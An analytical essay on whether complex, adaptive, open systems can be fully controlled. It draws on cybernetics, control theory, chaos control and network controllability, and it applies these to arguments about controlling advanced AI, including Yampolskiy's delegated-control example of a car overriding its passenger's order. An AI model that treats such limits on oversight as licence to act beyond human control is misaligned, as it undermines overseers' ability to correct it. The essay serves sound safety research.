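# Can complex, adaptive, open systems be fully controlled, and what can partial influence achieve?

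## The claim and the terms it uses

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves and one another. Complexity science is the study of systems made up of many interacting parts. Writers in both fields, and lately many who write about artificial intelligence, hold that nobody can fully control a system that is complex, adaptive and open to its surroundings. They mean absolute control, which is a guarantee, with no exceptions and no time limit, that the system will do what somebody has chosen. The usual examples are economies, ecosystems, cities and infections. People do affect all of these without having absolute control over them, for example when central banks raise interest rates or doctors prescribe antibiotics.

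### Controllers, disturbances and feedback

A controller is whoever or whatever observes a system and acts on it to bring about a chosen result. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heater on if the room is too cold or off if it is too warm. A disturbance is anything that pushes the system away from the chosen result and that the controller did not choose. For the thermostat, that could be a frosty night, an open window or a dozen guests.

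The thermostat works by feedback, a loop in which a system's output returns as part of its input. The heater changes the temperature, and the temperature determines whether the heater runs. This feedback is negative because it opposes changes, while positive feedback amplifies them. In *How can we think the complex?*, the systems theorists Gershenson and Heylighen give the example of a firm that grows exponentially by reinvesting its earnings in production, which increases its earnings. Their stock exchange example has both kinds of feedback. A higher price normally puts buyers off, which brings the price down after a delay, but it also leads speculators to expect a still higher price and buy more. They argue that where many such loops interlock and the delays vary, prediction becomes impossible in principle, because nobody knows whether the negative feedback will take effect before the positive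 feedback.

### Complex, adaptive, open

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its joint behaviour is hard to work out from the parts taken singly. Having many parts does not by itself make a system complex. Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, illustrates this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update in step. A cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries determines every update, and there are 256 possible tables. Rule 250 produces a simple, repetitive pattern. Rule 110 differs from it in three of the eight entries, and it produces structures that move along the row, collide and transform one another. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Gershenson writes that one has to run rule 110 to learn its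 future state. Rule 110 is therefore complex and rule 250 is not, although they have the same cells and connections.

An adaptive system is one whose parts or rules change in response to what happens to it. There is a sharper version in Sawicki, Berner and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems*. They separate a system's state, $X$, from its structure, $Y$, meaning the connections and strengths that shape how the state changes. In a non-adaptive system the state moves and the structure stays put:

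$$\dot{X} = f(X, Y), \qquad \dot{Y} = 0$$

(The dot means "rate of change of".) In an adaptive system the structure moves too, and the state helps to move it:

$$\dot{X} = f(X, Y), \qquad \dot{Y} = g(X, Y)$$

In a population of bacteria, $X$ might be the number of cells and $Y$ the mix of traits that determines how a drug affects them. An antibiotic kills the susceptible cells and the resistant ones multiply, so the second dose acts on a different population from the first. A thermostat is not adaptive in this sense, because its switching rule stays the same as the temperature changes.

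Gershenson defines adaptation more broadly, as any ability to change behaviour when facing a perturbation. By that standard the thermostat qualifies, as would nearly any machine with a sensor. The stricter sense is more useful here because the claim is meant to identify systems that stop responding to control in the way they used to. Sawicki and colleagues also point out that some disciplines ascribe adaptivity to the system and others to the method of controlling it.

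An open system exchanges matter, energy or information with its surroundings, and the claim concerns surroundings that the controller does not fully govern. A heated house is open because warmth leaks through the walls and people come in from the cold. All systems in the real world are open, as Gershenson insists. A sealed clock is nearly closed for a week or so, though heat still gets through its case. Only a mathematical object such as rule 110 is exactly closed, because nothing enters after the starting row.

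Two other uses of "open" can cause confusion. Worley (2024) explains in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* that in control theory, an open-loop system has no feedback, such as a heater on a timer. A thermostat is closed-loop, but the house it heats is still an open system. The other use goes back to the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) described cybernetics as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control", meaning that no signal or determining factor passes without somebody recording it. The claim is about systems that fail this condition because unrecorded influences reach them.

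| System | Complex? | Adaptive? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and the room it heats | No | No | Yes |
| Weather | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterial population | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed clock | No | No | Barely |

The clock has many parts, but it is complicated rather than complex because a watchmaker can work out the motion of the hands from the gears. The market is marked "yes" for adaptation because traders revise their strategies, including in response to regulators. The weather entry is debatable. By the strict definition the weather does not adapt, because air obeys the same equations after a storm as before it. Sawicki and colleagues do describe the Earth's climate as adapting, which is reasonable over centuries, as ice and forests spread or retreat, but not over the days that matter for next week's rain.

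### The argument in steps

Writers who make the claim seldom set it out in full. Put as strongly as it allows, it runs:

1. Complexity limits prediction. The interactions among the parts produce behaviour that the controller cannot foresee.
2. Openness admits disturbances that nobody has listed, so nobody can prepare a response to each of them beforehand.
3. Adaptation changes the system in response to control, so a method may stop working because people used it.
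4. A guarantee requires the controller to overcome all three of these obstacles for as long as the guarantee runs.

Therefore nobody can guarantee that a complex, adaptive and open system will do what they choose.

The sections on complexity, openness and adaptation test premises 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Premise 4 depends on what a guarantee requires, which the next section explains. The section on undecidability addresses the related question of whether anyone could prove such a guarantee in advance, even for a system whose rules they know completely.

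As worded, the first three premises describe obstacles, which people do overcome. The conclusion follows only if at least one of the three is beyond every possible controller for the whole run. Given premise 4, one is enough, so the defender's job is easier than it looks. A critic has to answer all three premises or reject the fourth.

However, there is a gap between Premise 1, which is about prediction, and the conclusion, which is about control. A thermostat holds a room near twenty degrees without predicting the weather or how many people will be in the room. Gershenson and Heylighen themselves write that a controller can ignore the causes of a deviation, however complicated, if it has some means of counteracting it. Their simplified example is a central bank that cools an overheating economy by raising interest rates, whatever caused the overheating. Gershenson gives a better example.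 He puts the limit for predicting a vehicle's position in city traffic at not much more than two minutes, then describes traffic lights that make no such prediction, give way to whichever street has more demand at the moment, and reduce waiting times by more than half. A limit on prediction limits control only where feedback is too slow, too weak or offers too few options to make up for it. Gershenson and Heylighen list much the same conditions, saying that the controller must react before the problem has grown, have a broad enough repertoire of responses, and know which one to use.

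Premise 2 has the opposite problem, because it may prove too much. If every real system is open, and every open system eventually meets a change that nobody foresaw, then absolute control is impossible even for a thermostat or a sealed clock. A cold enough winter will overwhelm any heater, yet nobody concludes that central heating is uncontrollable. On this reading, a guarantee with no time limit will fail whether or not the system is complex or adaptive. Complexity and adaptation affect how soon it fails, how badly, and how much warning people get, which is what anyone running a hospital or a fishery wants to know.

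The conclusion rules out a guarantee of the chosen result. It does not rule out influence, which means changing how likely the outcomes are, or bounding, which means keeping a system within a set of acceptable states without choosing its path among them. It also does not rule out removing a system, either from one place or from everywhere.

### Where the claim comes from

Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, hoped the field would yield effective methods for controlling complex systems such as brains and societies. He complained that scientists had spent two centuries on systems simple enough to study by varying one factor at a time, and that psychoses went untreated and economies faltered because brains and societies can't be studied this way. He proposed "first marking out what is achievable", since many earlier investigators had probably attempted the impossible. Two years later, in *Requisite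 variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, he examined what his law on the variety of responses a regulator needs implies for extremely complex systems.

According to *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the vocabulary of complex adaptive systems spread in the late twentieth century as a common language for describing systems of agents that learn and evolve together. Complex-systems research has direct roots in cybernetics. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield presents today's research as a revival and extension of the work of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics.

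Gershenson and Heylighen wrote in 2004 that people have to accept that they will never control or predict complex systems completely, but they also called feedback-based regulation potentially "extremely effective". In 2011, Gershenson concluded that "the perfect control of open systems is utopic" and counted showing this among the accomplishments of complexity science. That is generous, since his paper offers examples and an argument but no theorem about control. He argues that interactions generate new information, so some unpredictability always remains. He advises predicting where possible and building systems that can adapt when prediction fails.

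Writers on AI have since taken up the claim, often in a stronger form. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gathers arguments and evidence from several fields to show that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. The research programme *Limits to Control* studies this question, and its organisers define a fundamental limit as an absolute one that comes from physics or the system's own signalling, not from practical difficulty. In *Scientific American*, Marcus Arvan relies on something like premise 1 when he calls the attempt to align AI with human aims a fool's errand because of the scale involved. He compares it with chess, where 64 squares already allow more possible moves than the universe has atoms.

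Premise 3 is prominent in the literature on regulation. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies learn to design products around regulatory categories, so compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. Regulators should therefore, Paz argues, treat a rule as an intervention to watch and revise. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a "control paradox" in which installing more technology to control an AI system may make the system more complex. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, are more moderate. They find many properties of complex systems in AI and its surroundings, infer deep uncertainty, and propose principles for the timing and structure of regulation to address it.

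### Whether the argument is circular

A sceptic may suspect that "complex" is just another way of saying "hard to control". The claim would then be true by definition, and no evidence could count for or against it.

The charge of circularity is fair against some texts. Ashby called a system "very large" if a particular observer with particular resources could not completely observe, control or predict it, so that it "beats him by its richness and complexity". This did no harm in his book, where the term names a problem that the later chapters try to solve, but anyone who used it as a premise would be assuming the conclusion. Paz objects to people who use "complexity" as a synonym for difficulty, scale or uncertainty, and then describes a merely complicated system as one that experts with enough information can analyse and control, while complex systems differ in kind. If that contrast is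 a definition, complex systems are uncontrollable by definition. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) comes close to doing the same when it explains non-linearity, one of its five defining properties, as an unstable relationship between the size of an intervention and the size of its outcome.

The argument can define its three terms without mentioning control. Gershenson and Heylighen define a complex as two or more distinct parts joined so that they are difficult to separate. Sawicki and colleagues call a system adaptive when its structure depends on its state. A system is open when things cross its boundary. These definitions don't rule out control, because some systems that meet them can be controlled. Rule 110 is complex, but a programmer who can overwrite every cell at every step can make it display any pattern. A heated room is open, but a thermostat can regulate its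 temperature. A bacterial culture is complex, adaptive and open, but a laboratory technician can kill all of it with steam. Whether the three properties prevent control is therefore an empirical question.

The suspicion still partly applies to premise 1. If a complex system is by definition one whose joint behaviour is hard to work out from its parts, then "complexity limits prediction" is almost true by definition. It is not entirely so, because people can sometimes predict the whole without going through the parts. Ashby mentions the nineteenth-century physicist who could not hope to track the particles in an ordinary volume of gas but could say quite accurately how heating the container would change the pressure.

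Another worry is that the term "complex" is vague. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the defining features of complex systems vary from field to field. Gershenson and Heylighen deny that there is any universal measure of complexity or any unambiguous line between simple and complex. They allow only that, within an agreed frame of reference, one can sometimes call one system more complex than another, such as a firm with more divisions and more channels between them. Paz, who wants a difference in kind, would disagree. Gershenson and Heylighen's cautious view is easier to defend, but it weakens the argument, because a property that comes in degrees cannot by itself mark the point at which control becomes impossible. A system's complexity also depends largely on how the observer divides it up. Ashby asked whether a family of five is a simple system of five parts or a very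 complex one of $10^{25}$ atoms.

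## What absolute control would require

Premise 4 is about guarantees, and judging a guarantee of control requires knowing which kind of control it covers. People use the word "control" for at least four different achievements, and a driver can have some without the others.

### Reaching, returning, staying and arriving

In one sense, to control a system is to be able to put it into any state one likes. The engineer Rudolf Kalman made this idea precise in the 1960s. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain that a system is controllable in Kalman's sense if, wherever it starts, somebody can bring it to whatever state they choose within a finite time. For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, Kalman also found a test. Write the system as

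$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

where $x$ lists the $N$ variables that make up the state, $u$ lists the controller's inputs, $A$ holds the effects of the variables on one another, and $B$ holds the effects of the inputs on the variables. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, A^2B, \dots, A^{N-1}B]$ has rank $N$, which means that its columns point in $N$ independent directions. The columns of $B$ are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. Those of $AB$ are the directions in which these pushes spread through the interactions, and so on.

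Take a car on a straight road, with position and speed as its two variables and the pedals as its input. Ignoring friction,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad [B,\,AB]=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The pedals change the speed, and the speed changes the position. That gives two independent directions for two variables, so the driver can bring the car to any position at any speed. If one set of pedals operated two identical cars, the test would fail, because the driver couldn't change the gap between them. Liu and Barabási describe the same problem in networks, where a hub that drives two other nodes can't set them independently.

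Controllability is a weaker property than its name suggests. It means that a system can be brought to any state, not that it can be kept there. A driver can make a car pass a particular lamp post at 100 km/h, but a moment later the car is somewhere else. Kalman's equation also has no term for disturbances, and the test shows only that suitable inputs exist, not how to find them. According to *Networkcontrology* (2015), a large network with few inputs can pass the test and still be uncontrollable in practice, because the route to the chosen state becomes too long for a computer to calculate accurately, even if that state is close by. The test is also exact only for linear systems. The linear approximation of a parked car fails it because no pedal or steering wheel moves a stationary car sideways, yet drivers move cars sideways whenever they parallel park.

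Stabilisation means bringing a system back to a target after something has pushed it away. When a gust pushes a car towards the verge, for example, the driver steers back to the middle of the lane. Some systems return unaided, like a marble in a bowl. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, reserve the word "stability" for this intrinsic tendency to return. A stick balanced on a palm lacks it, so the hand has to keep moving to hold the stick upright.

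Control can also mean keeping a system inside a set of acceptable states. The driver stays between the lane markings, and it doesn't matter where between them. Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety as not leaving the desired set, and robustness as staying in it despite perturbations. They add that work on safety looks for worst-case guarantees, which researchers model as a game against an ideal adversary. (The section on bounding deals with safe sets, in which a controller can always manage this.)

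Finally, control can mean reaching a goal by any path. The driver wants to be at the station by six and may take any road, or leave the car and catch a bus.

It's possible to have one of these kinds of control without the others. A car with a jammed handbrake stays in its lane but can't go anywhere, and a train passenger reaches the city without being able to steer. So evidence against one kind of control may not count against the others. Nobody can put an economy into any state they like, but a central bank doesn't need that power to keep inflation between one and three per cent.

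### What a claim of control has to specify

Even with "control" defined, "the car is under control" is neither true nor false until someone specifies details such as the disturbances the car must withstand. The same car may be under control in a stiff breeze and out of control after a burst tyre.

| To specify | Lane-keeping on one trip | Absolute control |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and target | Sideways position, between the markings | Every variable, at any value the controller names |
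| Starting states | In lane, below 100 km/h, dry road | Any |
| Disturbances | Gusts up to 60 km/h | Anything at all |
| Duration | Two hours | For ever |
| Probability | 99.99 per cent | 100 per cent |

In symbols, let $K$ be the target set, $X_0$ the starting states, $D$ the disturbances, $T$ the duration and $p$ the probability. To control the system is then to ensure that, for every start in $X_0$ and every disturbance in $D$,

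$$\Pr\big(x(t)\in K \ \text{ for all } 0\le t\le T\big)\ \ge\ p$$

Absolute control would mean being able to hold every variable at any chosen value at all times, whatever else acts on the system. (If the aim is only to reach a state, the variables need to have the chosen values at some time, not at all times.) Some of these demands are impossible even in a simple system. For example, a car can't stay at a lamp post while travelling at 100 km/h. If other controllers can also act on the system, they can't all have absolute control unless they always want the same thing. The driver and the instructor in a dual-control car are in this position.

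### Three definitions from the debate about AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to choose goals that one could plausibly attain, and then attaining them reliably. Attaining the goals must also depend on someone's actions. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though a goal of having the sun rise would be met every morning, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. Nobody controls whether they win the lottery without cheating either, because winning is possible but nobody can do it reliably.

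Chin and colleagues list four requirements for absolute control. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them, as a driver does when a road is closed. Second, there must be a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Someone who can sense and decide but not intervene has oversight at most. Third, the controller must have requisite variety, Ashby's condition that it have enough different responses to match the disturbances. Here Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A powerful boiler configured never to run at full power may still leave the house cold in a blizzard. Fourth, the goals of any subsystems must align well enough with those of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to reach their stops on time, but it can ignore their unrelated personal goals. Rules that keep the drivers in line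 also leave them fewer responses when something goes wrong.

Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody ever has absolute control, because nobody can be certain of attaining a goal, control loops can fail, no system has a response to every possible disturbance, and delegating gives some control away. They are right, but their first three reasons, like premise 2, apply equally to a thermostat.

They also hold that control comes in degrees and depends on who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. According to *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction*, controllability in control theory is a yes-or-no question, though one may informally call a system "very controllable" if a small push at the right frequency produces a large response. The two views are mostly compatible once someone has filled in the table above. Each fully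 specified claim is then true or false, and one controller has more control than another if more of the demanding claims are true of it. Chin and colleagues' formula gives a yes or a no for each pairing of a goal with a system for reaching it.

The weak point of their definition is the word "reliably", which they leave to the context and to whoever sets the goal. Under this definition, a person who has learned to want only what is within reach counts as being in control, even if very little is within reach.

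The *Limits to Control* programme uses Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, under which A controls B if A can influence B to reach the set of states that A wants. A thermostat meets this definition, but the required duration is demanding. *Limits to Control* takes "long term" to mean forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. An earlier version of the same page, Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, puts the practical figure at over a thousand years.

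How long control must last matters a great deal. If control has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, it has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000, and no chance of lasting for ever.

However, the programme requires very little for safety, only that the conditions AI produces stay within the range humans need to survive. Its claim is therefore about keeping a system within very wide limits for a very long time, which is a much narrower target than absolute control and harder to dismiss. The programme also requires the controller to detect, model and simulate the effects of a fully autonomous AI in order to correct them. Control doesn't always require this, since a crash barrier keeps cars on the road without modelling anything. The programme would have to show that controlling a fully autonomous AI does.

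Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control by how an AI interprets what people want. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
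- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It drives to the gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He also mentions a hybrid in which human and machine merge, but expects the human part to become a bottleneck that eventually drops out.

All four cars might be equally reliable. They differ in who chooses the target, which engineers usually take as given. Yampolskiy argues that no option is satisfactory, because people who keep control may give contradictory or malicious orders, and people who let the machine decide are no longer in control. He concludes that nobody can have both control and safety. This is a real difficulty, but it is separate from the difficulty of making a system do what somebody has chosen. It would remain even if a car perfectly obeyed a drunk passenger, and no theorem about complexity would worsen or remove it.

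Yampolskiy concedes that a program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable". This is true of the program as a piece of mathematics, but the computer that runs it can still lose power.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* sets a stricter standard, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. Under this definition, any limit on prediction is also a limit on control, so even a thermostat doesn't completely control a room's temperature.

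### Aircraft are not absolutely controlled either

Bridges and airliners don't meet the standard of absolute control either, and engineers don't guarantee it. For aircraft systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their consequences and gives each class a maximum average rate. A major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a hazardous failure, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore have to assume that any one part may fail on any flight.

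The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators wanted all catastrophic system failures together to occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that such a failure could happen in at most a hundred ways and divided the allowance equally among them.

The permitted rate is very low but not zero. Suppose a thousand aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure that occurs at exactly the permitted rate has about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time, and a hundred different kinds of failure, each occurring at that rate, would together cause about nine catastrophes. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and it also relies on fail-safe design and engineering judgement.

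The figures also depend on conditions like those in the table. People must build the aircraft to the approved design and follow the approved procedures for flying and maintaining it. Gusts, ice, lightning and bird strikes count as external events, but sabotage does not. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, so analysts may assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states they could be in. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned series of checks intended to catch errors in the requirements, the design and its implementation. The numerical limits apply to hazards the FAA calls "statistically controllable".

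If the claim that complex, adaptive, open systems can't be fully controlled means only that 100 per cent control is out of reach, it is true but unimportant, because people board aircraft that don't meet that standard either. Some of the literature shows only this. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive impossibility results, such as those of Gödel and Turing, rule out "100%-guarantees for security". Engineers who never offered such a guarantee can accept that conclusion without changing how they work.

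### The claim that remains

Yampolskiy answers that the stakes make the difference. He thinks people can at best build "Safer AI", and that with existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this can't be right, because a one per cent chance of extinction is far better than a ten per cent chance, and "safer" would mean nothing if safety didn't come in degrees. But he has a point about the stakes. Brcic and Yampolskiy call an outcome catastrophic if the system can never return from it to the desired states. A driver who drifts over the line can steer back, and an airline that loses an aircraft can ground the rest of the fleet and find the cause. When no recovery is possible after the first failure, the total probability of failure over the whole period matters more than the rate per hour.

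A better version of the claim is that nobody can give a failure rate, even a high one, and support it with evidence for systems such as economies and epidemics. What the FAA leaves out of its numbers corresponds quite closely to the first three premises: systems with too many states to test (complexity), external conditions more severe than the certification standards cover (openness), and people who respond to what the system does, including saboteurs (adaptation). These are exceptions in an aircraft, where engineers surround them with backup systems, safety margins and trained crews, but they may make up most of an economy or an epidemic. The lack of a supportable failure rate would matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system. It still wouldn't show that control is impossible, because pilots manage well enough without anybody knowing the probability of pilot error.

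The claim is strongest when control has to last indefinitely. As the example of the thousand years showed, any constant risk of failure, however small, makes failure certain eventually, but a falling risk may not. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all time is below one in five hundred. So it is at least coherent to guarantee control indefinitely with a probability slightly under 100 per cent. To rule out such a guarantee, a defender of the claim has to rule out every way of making the risk fall fast enough. Yampolskiy quotes a similar requirement from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky says that to prove an AI can't keep its goals stable while rewriting itself, one would have to show that it can't do so with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds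 of changes.

The defender could argue instead that the risk might fall that fast but nobody could know it had. Aviation regulators trust their figures largely because they draw on decades of service experience, including accidents that investigators could study. Old records are a poor guide to how a constantly changing system will fail next, and nobody could investigate a failure that killed everyone.

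## Complexity: whether many interacting parts prevent control

Premise 1 is that the interactions in a complex system produce behaviour that a controller cannot foresee. The best evidence is chaos, motion that follows exact rules without any randomness but cannot be forecast far ahead. According to Scientific American's *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*, many complex systems are inherently unpredictable because tiny causes can have enormous effects. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz called this the butterfly effect.

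### Why long forecasts fail

A one-line formula is enough to produce chaos. The logistic map is a rough model of a population that breeds once a year on a limited food supply:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in year $n$, as a fraction of the most the habitat could hold, and $r$ sets its growth rate. When $r$ is 3.9, the population fluctuates between roughly 0.1 and 0.98 and almost never settles into a repeating pattern.

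Suppose two forecasters use this formula, and one starts from a population figure that is off by a millionth. The error grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year on average, so after about 28 years the two forecasts are unrelated. Measuring the starting population a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 14 years, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 14. This sensitive dependence on starting conditions limits long forecasts because each equal extension multiplies the accuracy required, and no measurement is perfectly accurate.

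### Holding a chaotic system in place

Sensitivity also helps a controller, since a small push now has a large effect later. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to use this effect in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly. These orbits are unstable, so the system passes close to one and then veers away. The controller chooses an orbit, waits until the system comes near it, and then adjusts a parameter slightly at each step to keep the system there.

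In the logistic map, the simplest orbit is a fixed point, a population that reproduces itself exactly. With $r = 3.9$ it lies at $x^* = 1 - 1/r \approx 0.744$. The slope of the map there is $2 - r = -1.9$, so a small deviation nearly doubles each year and switches sides. If nobody intervenes, a deviation of 0.005 takes the population to about 0.26 seven years later. But changing $r$ also moves next year's population, by $x^*(1-x^*) \approx 0.19$ per unit of change. Writing $d_n$ for the deviation in year $n$ and $\Delta r_n$ for the change in $r$ that year,

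$$d_{n+1} \approx -1.9\,d_n + 0.19\,\Delta r_n$$

The next deviation is zero if $\Delta r_n$ is ten times $d_n$. To cancel a deviation of 0.005, the controller raises $r$ by 0.05, or a little over one per cent. Because the equation is approximate, a deviation of about 0.0002 remains. The following year, a change in $r$ of about 0.002 removes most of it. The controller only has to forecast one year ahead, so it can work even though a forecast for year 40 is worthless.

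The method is slow to take effect. If $r$ can change by at most 0.05, the controller has to wait until the population comes within 0.005 of the fixed point, which typically takes about a hundred years. Halving the permitted change roughly doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues derived a general rule for how the wait depends on the permitted change, and the average waits in their simulations of a two-variable chaotic map agreed well with it. Noise can also disrupt control. A large enough random kick throws the system off the orbit, and it then moves chaotically until it comes close enough to be controlled again, so the method is useless if such kicks are frequent.

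Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can even be an advantage for control. A small adjustment to a system with a steady rhythm changes that rhythm only slightly, but a chaotic system has many different orbits, and a controller can switch between them with small adjustments.

Experimenters also don't need to know the system's equations, because they can estimate what the method requires from a record of one measured quantity. Within months, Mark Spano and two colleagues used the method in a laboratory to hold a chaotic physical system on an orbit that repeated every cycle, then on one that repeated every two cycles, and they could switch between them at will. Ott and Spano (1995), in an article also called *Controlling Chaos*, cite later experiments on lasers, an oscillating chemical reaction, heart tissue and brain tissue.

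So unpredictability over long periods doesn't by itself prevent control. However, the method only holds a system on an orbit it already has, and doesn't let the controller choose an arbitrary path. The logistic map also has only one variable, so it is chaotic without being complex in the sense used here, and controlling it doesn't show whether many interacting parts prevent control. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015) still described the control of chaos as feasible only in systems with few variables.

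### How many parts a controller has to drive

Nobody can set every gene in an organism or every species in a lake the way a programmer can set every cell of rule 110, so it matters how few parts a controller has to act on directly. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, calculated this number for 37 real networks. They treated each network as a linear system and looked for the smallest number of "driver nodes", the nodes that need their own separate signals for a controller to be able to bring the whole network to any state. Nobody knows the strengths of most links in real networks, so they calculated how many driver nodes would be enough for almost any strengths.

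The number of nodes a controller must drive depends on how independent signals can spread. In a chain, where each node affects the next, driving the first node is enough. If a hub affects three other nodes, they all receive the same signal, so the controller must drive two of them as well as the hub. For a network of any shape, Liu and colleagues proved that the nodes to drive can be found from the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. The controller must drive every node that none of these links points to.

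| Network | Nodes | Share the controller must drive |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 54.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone users | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

Liu and colleagues had expected gene networks to need few drivers, because they exist to regulate cells, and networks of people to need many, because people are supposed to be hard to steer. They found nearly the opposite. The number of parts was a poor guide, since the largest network in the table needs one of the smallest shares of drivers. The number of links each node has mattered most. Sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links need the most drivers, and the drivers tend not to be the hubs. In a random network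 with an average of $k$ links per node, the share is roughly $e^{-k/2}$ when $k$ is large, or about 5 per cent for six links and 0.7 per cent for ten. This counts against premise 1, which treats interactions as the obstacle, because interactions here carry the controller's signal and having more of them helps.

These figures depend heavily on how a node behaves when it receives no signals. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) accept the mathematics but point out that in the underlying equations such a node usually keeps its value forever. In reality, proteins break down, animals die and neurons return to rest. Once each node has some such dynamics of its own, a single signal is enough to control almost any network.

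The two identical cars from the previous section show why. One set of pedals can't change the difference between their speeds. If one car has more drag, though, it slows down faster whenever the driver eases off, so a suitable sequence of pedal presses can bring each car to its own chosen speed. A single signal may still have to enter the network in many places. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) includes a case in which the signal has to connect to every node.

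Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one input could control a food web "neither reasonable nor practical" and take it as evidence against using the test in this way. If accounting for protein decay can reduce the number of inputs a gene network needs from nearly one per node to one, we can learn little from the count about how hard the network is to control. They suggest asking whether a system is almost uncontrollable.

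### Controllable on paper

A network can pass Kalman's test and still require enormous effort. Engineers measure effort by squaring the input and adding it up over time, and they call the total the control energy. The term covers more than physical energy. In a social network, according to *Controlling complex networks* (2012), the effort goes into changing a few people's opinions. The least energy that will bring a linear system to a chosen state by a deadline is

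$$E_{\min} = \beta^{T} W^{-1} \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the gap between the chosen state and the state the system would drift to unaided. The matrix $W$, called the controllability Gramian, describes how far inputs can move the system in each direction in the time available. If they can hardly move it in some direction, $W$ is close to zero there and the energy is huge.

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, illustrate this with a chain in which the controller drives only the first node. The chain passes Kalman's test as comfortably as any system can, but its Gramian gets close to useless as the chain grows. Their formula for the Gramian gives the least energy needed to move the last node by one unit, in one unit of time, with every other node back at its starting value at the end:

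| Nodes in the chain | Least energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 4 | 100,800 |
| 5 | about 25 million |
| 6 | about 10 billion |

The two-node chain is the car on a straight road from the previous section. Doubling the time cuts the six-node figure by a factor of about 2,000. Extra time helps this much because nothing in this chain decays. If the nodes' values decayed, the effects of early pushes would fade, and extra time would soon stop helping.

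Larger networks behave similarly. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) shows that the energy needed for control grows exponentially with the number of links between a driver and its target, so the few most distant targets account for most of the energy.

Limited numerical precision can also prevent control. Sun and Motter simulated random networks that a single input could control in theory, calculated the lowest-energy inputs, and checked whether the network ended up within a millionth of a unit of its target. With ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, the calculation almost always failed when the controller drove fewer than about a fifth of the nodes, and almost always worked somewhat above that share. Extra digits make little difference in a large network, because the precision needed grows exponentially as the number of driven nodes falls.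 Sun and Motter compare this limit to the impossibility of long-range prediction in chaotic systems.

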